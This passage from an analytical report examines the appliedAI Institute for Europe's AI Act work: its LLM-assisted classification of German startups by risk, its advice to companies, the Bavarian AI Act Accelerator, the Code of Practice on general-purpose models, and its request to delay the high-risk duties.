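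The reviewers made almost no changes in the other direction, and moved none of the 362 startups that the models had put in the two lower classes up to high-risk. The models may have missed none, since they leaned towards caution and a single flagged use case was enough to make a whole startup high-risk. But the reviewers saw each label before deciding, and people tend to accept an answer they have been shown, especially when it comes with a fluent justification. The zero in the table could therefore also mean that the reviewers overlooked high-risk systems the models had missed.

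The 89.6 per cent therefore measures how often the reviewers accepted the models' labels. It would be better evidence of accuracy if they had classified at least a sample without seeing those labels. In Kaiserslautern, where reviewers did work that way, all three agreed on only 60.5 per cent of the systems before discussion, and each pair agreed on 68 to 74 per cent. This gap makes near-perfect agreement on the high-risk class look suspicious, but it does not measure the effect of seeing the labels first, because the two projects used different descriptions and versions of the law.

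The accuracy figure also leaves out the 69 startups that were hardest to classify. The Institute revised its prompt after early checks showed the models misclassifying certain kinds of use case, but it did not report testing the revised prompt on new examples. It chose the lighter review because it wanted an exploratory map of the market rather than a certification of individual products.

Even people who work on an AI system can struggle to classify it. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) watched 11 employees of a large industrial company use a web tool to classify their own AI projects under the final Act, then had 67 others use the tool alone. In the first group, only half of those who answered a follow-up questionnaire felt confident classifying projects without help. In the second, 21 people had trouble with particular questions, and nine of them named the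 one about whether existing EU product law requires an assessment by an outside body.

Whether a product needs an outside assessment decides whether it is high-risk under Annex I, so this matters for many of the health and transport startups. The Institute's reviewers had to judge it from summaries of websites. They noted, for example, that only some AI-powered machines need an outside assessment, and that this can change under the new EU machinery rules.

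### Is the Commission's range too low?

The appliedAI Institute for Europe classified 25.4 per cent of the startups in its study as high-risk, judging each by its riskiest use case. The Commission estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would be high-risk. The Institute concluded that its figure "significantly exceeds" the Commission's, but one is a share of startups and the other a share of applications. A startup with three harmless products and one high-risk product counts as high-risk in the study, although only a quarter of its products are.

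A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that every use case has the same chance of being high-risk, independently of the startup's other use cases. With 3.9 use cases per startup, a chance of 7.2 per cent is enough to make about a quarter of startups high-risk:

1 − (1 − 0.072)^3.9 ≈ 0.25

On these assumptions, the Institute's result would fall well within the Commission's range. This is an illustration and not an estimate, because independence is unrealistic. A company that makes one medical device is likely to make others, and this clustering would raise the share of high-risk use cases above 7.2 per cent.

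If each of the 142 high-risk startups had exactly one high-risk use case, about 6.5 per cent of all use cases would be high-risk. If all their use cases were high-risk, the share would be about 25 per cent, assuming that they have as many use cases as other startups. The study gives only the share of startups, but the Institute could calculate a share of use cases directly comparable with the Commission's, because the models labelled all 2,451 use cases.

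Counting startups is still useful for some purposes, such as estimating how many must pay for a quality management system. A startup needs one if any of its products is high-risk, so the relevant figure is a quarter.

The other counts differ in what they measure too:

| Source | What the figure covers | High-risk share |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | all AI applications (an assumption) | 5–15% |
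| *AI Act Impact Survey* | flagship products of 113 startups, by their own account | 33–50% |
| appliedAI, 2023 | 106 systems in companies | 18–58% |
| Hauer and colleagues | 514 German AI projects | 31% |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe, 2026 | 559 German startups, by riskiest use case | 25% |

The two studies from 2023 counted individual systems, as the Commission did, and both found a higher share of high-risk systems than its estimate of 5 to 15 per cent. They are the better evidence that the estimate is too low, but neither sample was representative and both studies used drafts of the law. The Commission's estimate also covers software that large companies build for themselves, which a sample of startups cannot represent.

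The 25.4 per cent is uncertain even as a share of startups. The Institute left out the 69 startups it could not classify, which in effect assumes that they resemble the rest. With all 628 startups counted, the share would be 22.6 per cent if none of the 69 were high-risk and 33.6 per cent if all of them were. The true figure is unlikely to be near 33.6 per cent, because some of the 69 were left unclassified over doubts unrelated to the high-risk class. For one tool that scans the news, for instance, the reviewers were unsure only whether it generated text and so had transparency obligations.

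The Institute also ignored the Article 6(3) exemption, because the Commission had not yet explained how to apply it. Applying it could only lower the number of high-risk startups. But medical devices and much recruitment software do not qualify for it, so many of the 142 would probably remain high-risk. The Commission published draft guidelines after the Institute had finished its analysis, and these could change other classifications in either direction.

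## What appliedAI advises companies and asks of lawmakers

appliedAI's advice to companies goes back to the 2023 study, which Liebl and Klein ended with recommendations for firms that build AI systems and firms that buy them. The Initiative and the Institute have since added guides and courses.

### From first idea to changed product

appliedAI advises companies that build an AI system to classify it early, because a high-risk classification raises the cost and may undo the business case. People with technical, legal and commercial knowledge should classify it together with someone who knows how staff will use it. Before making a larger investment, the company should have a lawyer confirm the classification, including for versions it may build later. The lawyer's opinion does not bind the authorities, but it makes planning safer.

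A company that buys a system should ask the vendor which risk class the system falls into and whether that class applies to the planned use. It should also talk to the vendor before changing the use, because under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that gives a non-high-risk system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. An employer that starts ranking job applicants with a general office assistant could take on a provider's duties without noticing.

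In its 2026 startup study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe advised startups to repeat the risk classification whenever the product or its use changes. Shift-planning software, for example, may be low-risk if it relies on expected customer numbers, but can easily become high-risk if it uses characteristics of the employees.

A weaker recommendation dates from 2023, when Liebl and Klein suggested that companies concentrate on valuable systems in a low risk class. They named departments that tend to have few high-risk systems, including research, production and logistics, where the reviewers had been unable to classify more than half of the systems. The advice assumes that most of the unclassified systems would turn out to be low-risk, but elsewhere in the study Liebl and Klein expected cautious companies to treat them as high-risk.

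### The Bavarian AI Act Accelerator

The Institute teaches much of this in the Bavarian AI Act Accelerator (Bayerischer KI-Innovationsbeschleuniger), which serves startups, small and mid-sized companies and public bodies in Bavaria. Bavaria's digital ministry is paying €1.6 million for the project from December 2024 to December 2026, according to its *KMUs bei der Umsetzung des „AI Act“ der EU unterstützen* (2025). The minister, Fabian Mehring, openly criticizes the AI Act and calls the project a shield against EU regulation.

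In its first year the Accelerator held more than 40 live training sessions and six networking events, and identified 60 open-source tools for high-risk AI. *Europaweit einzigartig* (Bayerisches Staatsministerium für Digitales, 2026) reports that the Accelerator reached about 4,000 people, mostly managers and specialists. The ministry does not explain how it counted them. It also writes that many participants now comply faster and at lower cost, but gives no figures. The two-year funding ends a year before the duties for Annex III systems begin, although the ministry has described the two years as an initial term.

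The introductory course is free and has three modules of 90 to 120 minutes each. Its brochure, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *AI Act Kompakt*, lists the topics as the basics of the law, the classification of systems and roles, and the steps to conformity. It also says that most AI systems carry minimal risk and no obligations. A more technical course, described in appliedAI Institute for Europe's *AI Act Engineering*, shows developers how to break a high-risk requirement into parts and meet many of them with existing open-source tools. It also covers the remaining gaps in standards and engineering practice.

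Researchers in the project's research arm, at LMU Munich, the Technical University of Munich and the University of Technology Nuremberg, want to put the Act's requirements into formal terms so that software can check AI systems against them, according to LMU's *Helping companies implement the EU’s AI Act* (2025). By March 2026 the ministry was describing the planned checks as partly or fully automated. The Institute's startup study warns against relying on automation or simple checklists to classify systems. Software may be able to check whether a system keeps logs, but judging whether a tool materially influences a hiring decision is much harder to automate.

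For larger companies, the Initiative published appliedAI's *AI Act Governance* (2025), based on working groups with more than 15 corporate partners. *AI Act Governance* divides the work into three layers. Senior managers and governance staff set the policies, data and AI architects build them into shared infrastructure and templates, and project teams apply them and produce evidence of compliance. The guide also links the high-risk requirements to existing international standards, which companies can use as a guide but which do not have the legal effect of harmonised standards.

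A regulatory manager at the medical technology firm Carl Zeiss Meditec advises readers of the guide to compare what they already have with the Act's requirements and add only what is missing. This is less work for a medical device maker than for a young software company, which may have no quality management system.

### How far guidance helps

Schnitzer and colleagues' study of employees at a large industrial company gives some idea of how well such guidance works, although it tested the researchers' own web tool, not appliedAI's material. The tool led users through a series of questions and offered definitions, worked examples, links to the law and an expert's contact details.

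Users opened the definitions and examples most often. Only 9 per cent of the 67 people who worked alone clicked on the expert's details, but in the questionnaire afterwards they rated access to an expert the most helpful form of support. Links to the legal text helped least. Schnitzer and colleagues recommended an official catalogue of classified examples with reasons. The Institute's Risk Classification Database resembles such a catalogue, but it is unofficial and predates the final Act.

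Users' mistakes support the advice to involve several kinds of expert. Some users answered the questions about prohibited practices by imagining how someone might misuse their system, when they should have considered its intended use. Users also had trouble with the term "safety component" because the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules define it differently, so an engineer who knows one definition can misapply the other without noticing.

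The advice to classify early is hard to follow. Users were less sure of their answers when a system was still in development or had many functions, as is usual for a startup's product. An early classification can still help a company spot problems, but it may no longer apply to the next version.

The researchers did not report how many systems participants classified correctly, so the study shows where people felt unsure but not how often they were wrong. Each participant worked alone, so the study also does not show whether the mixed teams that appliedAI recommends do better.

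### A hiring tool built on someone else's model

Suppose a German startup builds a tool that screens job applicants, using a large language model from an American company. The tool is high-risk under Annex III, and the startup, as its provider, must manage the tool's risks, document how it uses the model, and reach and declare an appropriate level of accuracy. To do this, the startup needs to know what the model does well, where it fails and whether it treats some groups of applicants worse than others.

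The AI Act requires the model's maker to give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations. Annex XII lists the minimum information they must receive, and Annex XI lists the minimum the maker must document for national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models.

| Information about the model | Downstream providers | Authorities, on request |
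|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and acceptable uses | yes | yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | yes | yes |
| Type and origin of the training data, and how the maker curated it | yes | yes |
| Methods for detecting bias in the data | not listed | yes |
| Computing power and energy used | not listed | yes |

For a hiring tool, the fourth row matters most. The startup can partly make up for the gap by testing, for example by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores. Such a test can reveal bias, but not its source or whether the model's next version will have it too.

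The gap has less effect on the startup's duties for data quality. If the startup does not train a model itself, the Act's data rules for high-risk systems apply only to its test data. If it fine-tunes the model on past applications, the rules also cover that data. Fine-tuning could also make the startup the provider of a general-purpose model, but under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this generally happens only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training, which a startup is unlikely to come near.

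Makers of free, open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk, so the startup could examine such a model itself but might receive no documentation. The Institute therefore advises startups to choose a model partly by what technical information its maker supplies, especially for high-risk products. A small customer has little power to negotiate for more information, which is why the Institute took an interest in the Code of Practice.

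### The Institute and the Code of Practice

In spring 2025 the appliedAI Institute for Europe commented on the third draft of the Code. It welcomed the public Model Documentation Form, a standard list of facts that would let downstream providers compare models, but objected that these providers would not be given details of a model's architecture, data management and energy use. It argued that makers of high-risk systems might be unable to comply with the Act without these details. It said that if they were withheld to protect trade secrets or security, the drafters should state this publicly.

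The Institute's case was strongest on architecture, which Annex XII names explicitly. It was partly right about data, because the Act entitles downstream providers to information about the data's type, origin and curation, but not about everything the maker does to manage it. The Institute's request for information about energy use went beyond what the Act requires, and it did not explain how a missing energy figure would stop a company from complying.

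The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025. Its form largely follows the Act's annexes in dividing information between downstream providers and the authorities. Downstream providers receive a general description of the architecture and information on the type, origin and curation of the data, while the authorities receive information on energy use and the methods for detecting bias. The general description may include little more than the fact that the model is a transformer, the usual design for language models. But signatories also promise to answer requests for further information that a downstream provider needs to comply, normally within 14 days. This promise could be more useful to the hiring startup than the form, though it is subject to trade secret protection.

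The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 28 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and must show in other ways that it meets its transparency duties. Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The Act still applies to these three companies' models in the EU, but a startup that uses one cannot rely on the Code's form or its deadline for answers.

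In its sharpest criticism, the Institute accused the drafters of putting "existential" risks above risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights when setting out what makers of the most capable models have to assess. It called this an "unacceptable deviation from the expectations of lawmakers".

The third draft did have two tiers. It required every signatory to assess four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. It listed others, including risks to fundamental rights, "for potential consideration". But "existential" describes the first tier poorly, because an AI-assisted cyberattack on a hospital or a pathogen designed with a model's help would harm public health and safety even if it didn't threaten humanity's survival. The third draft did demote fundamental rights, since the first draft,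 of November 2024, had put large-scale discrimination among the risks that signatories had to treat as systemic.

The drafters could point to the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a risk to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models and able to spread widely through the products built on them. Much discrimination isn't specific to those capabilities, since a simple model trained on biased hiring records can discriminate too. The Act covers such discrimination through its rules for high-risk systems, which apply to a hiring tool whichever model it uses.

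This does not fully answer the Institute. The same definition includes negative effects on fundamental rights, and recital 110 lists harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. If thousands of employers use tools built on one model, its bias could shut the same people out of jobs across the market, and no single maker of hiring tools can see or correct that harm.

The final Code moved some way towards the Institute's position. Signatories must now consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole when they identify systemic risks. They must still assess the four risks from the third draft in every case. Discrimination is not one of those four, so whether a company assesses it in depth depends on which risks the company itself identifies.

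The Institute also complained that downstream providers would learn nothing about how model makers manage these risks, because the documentation would go only to the AI Office. Under the final Code, signatories publish summaries when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Downstream providers such as the hiring startup still have no general right to the full reports.

### The request for more time

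In March 2026, while lawmakers were negotiating the Digital Omnibus, the Institute asked them in *Input on the AI Omnibus* (Klein, Niemeyer and Deo, 2026) to postpone the duties for high-risk systems to fixed dates. It argued that standards and Commission guidance were late and that many member states had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the law. It opposed tying the start to the publication of standards, because companies could not plan around a moving date. It also asked lawmakers to settle the dates first and leave substantive changes for a slower review.

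That month, the German AI Association (2026), which represents more than 580 companies, asked for the same dates. Unlike the Institute, it wanted the dates to be postponed automatically if the standards were not ready. This would protect companies from having to comply without standards, but it would bring back much of the uncertainty that both organisations complained about.

| Issue | Klein and colleagues | German AI Association | Outcome |
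|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties | December 2027 and August 2028, fixed | the same dates, later if standards are late | the same dates, fixed |
| Marking of AI-made content | February 2027 for all providers | six extra months for systems already on the market | December 2026 for certain systems already on the market, August 2026 for others |
| Registering systems exempt under Article 6(3) | replace with disclosure to customers | abolish | still expected in the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 |

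The Institute got the high-risk dates it wanted, but both were already in the Commission's proposal as the latest possible start, so the match doesn't show that it influenced the outcome. It got only part of the delay it sought for marking AI-made content. Lawmakers did not grant the six extra months it had requested for companies that must label the deepfakes they publish. The Institute's startup study repeated the call for delay, but it came out after negotiators had reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026.

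Opponents of delay worried about the people these systems affect. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor warned that postponement could weaken the protection of fundamental rights while AI was spreading quickly. A job applicant wrongly rejected by software in early 2027 cannot rely on the Act's high-risk rules, although data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply.

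The rule for older systems makes this objection stronger. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin generally has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Each month of delay therefore adds systems that may stay outside the rules for years. Klein and colleagues supported this rule and wanted it to cover new units of the same model, arguing that such products had already proved to protect health and safety adequately. This is plausible for a lift or a medical device, which has to meet older product laws, but recruitment software may never have had a comparable check.

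The late standards were still a strong practical reason for delay, but they did not stop companies from preparing, as the Accelerator's own engineering course shows.

Klein and colleagues proposed a compromise on registration. A provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption would no longer enter its system in the EU database, but would have to give prospective customers its reasons. An employer could then check the claim before buying a hiring tool, but researchers and rejected applicants could not, because the system would no longer be listed publicly. The German AI Association thought providers need only keep their reasons on file for the authorities, while the data protection bodies wanted to keep registration.

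The Institute also supported removing companies' duty to ensure that their staff have sufficient AI literacy, or at least ending fines for a lack of training alone. Klein and colleagues wrote that the duty had produced box-ticking courses and a "partially fraudulent market" in overpriced training. The German AI Association welcomed a plan to shift responsibility to the Commission and member states, but in the same statement it called for the duty to be kept and clarified. The Institute's position is partly against appliedAI's own interest, because a legal duty to train staff creates demand for courses like those appliedAI runs.
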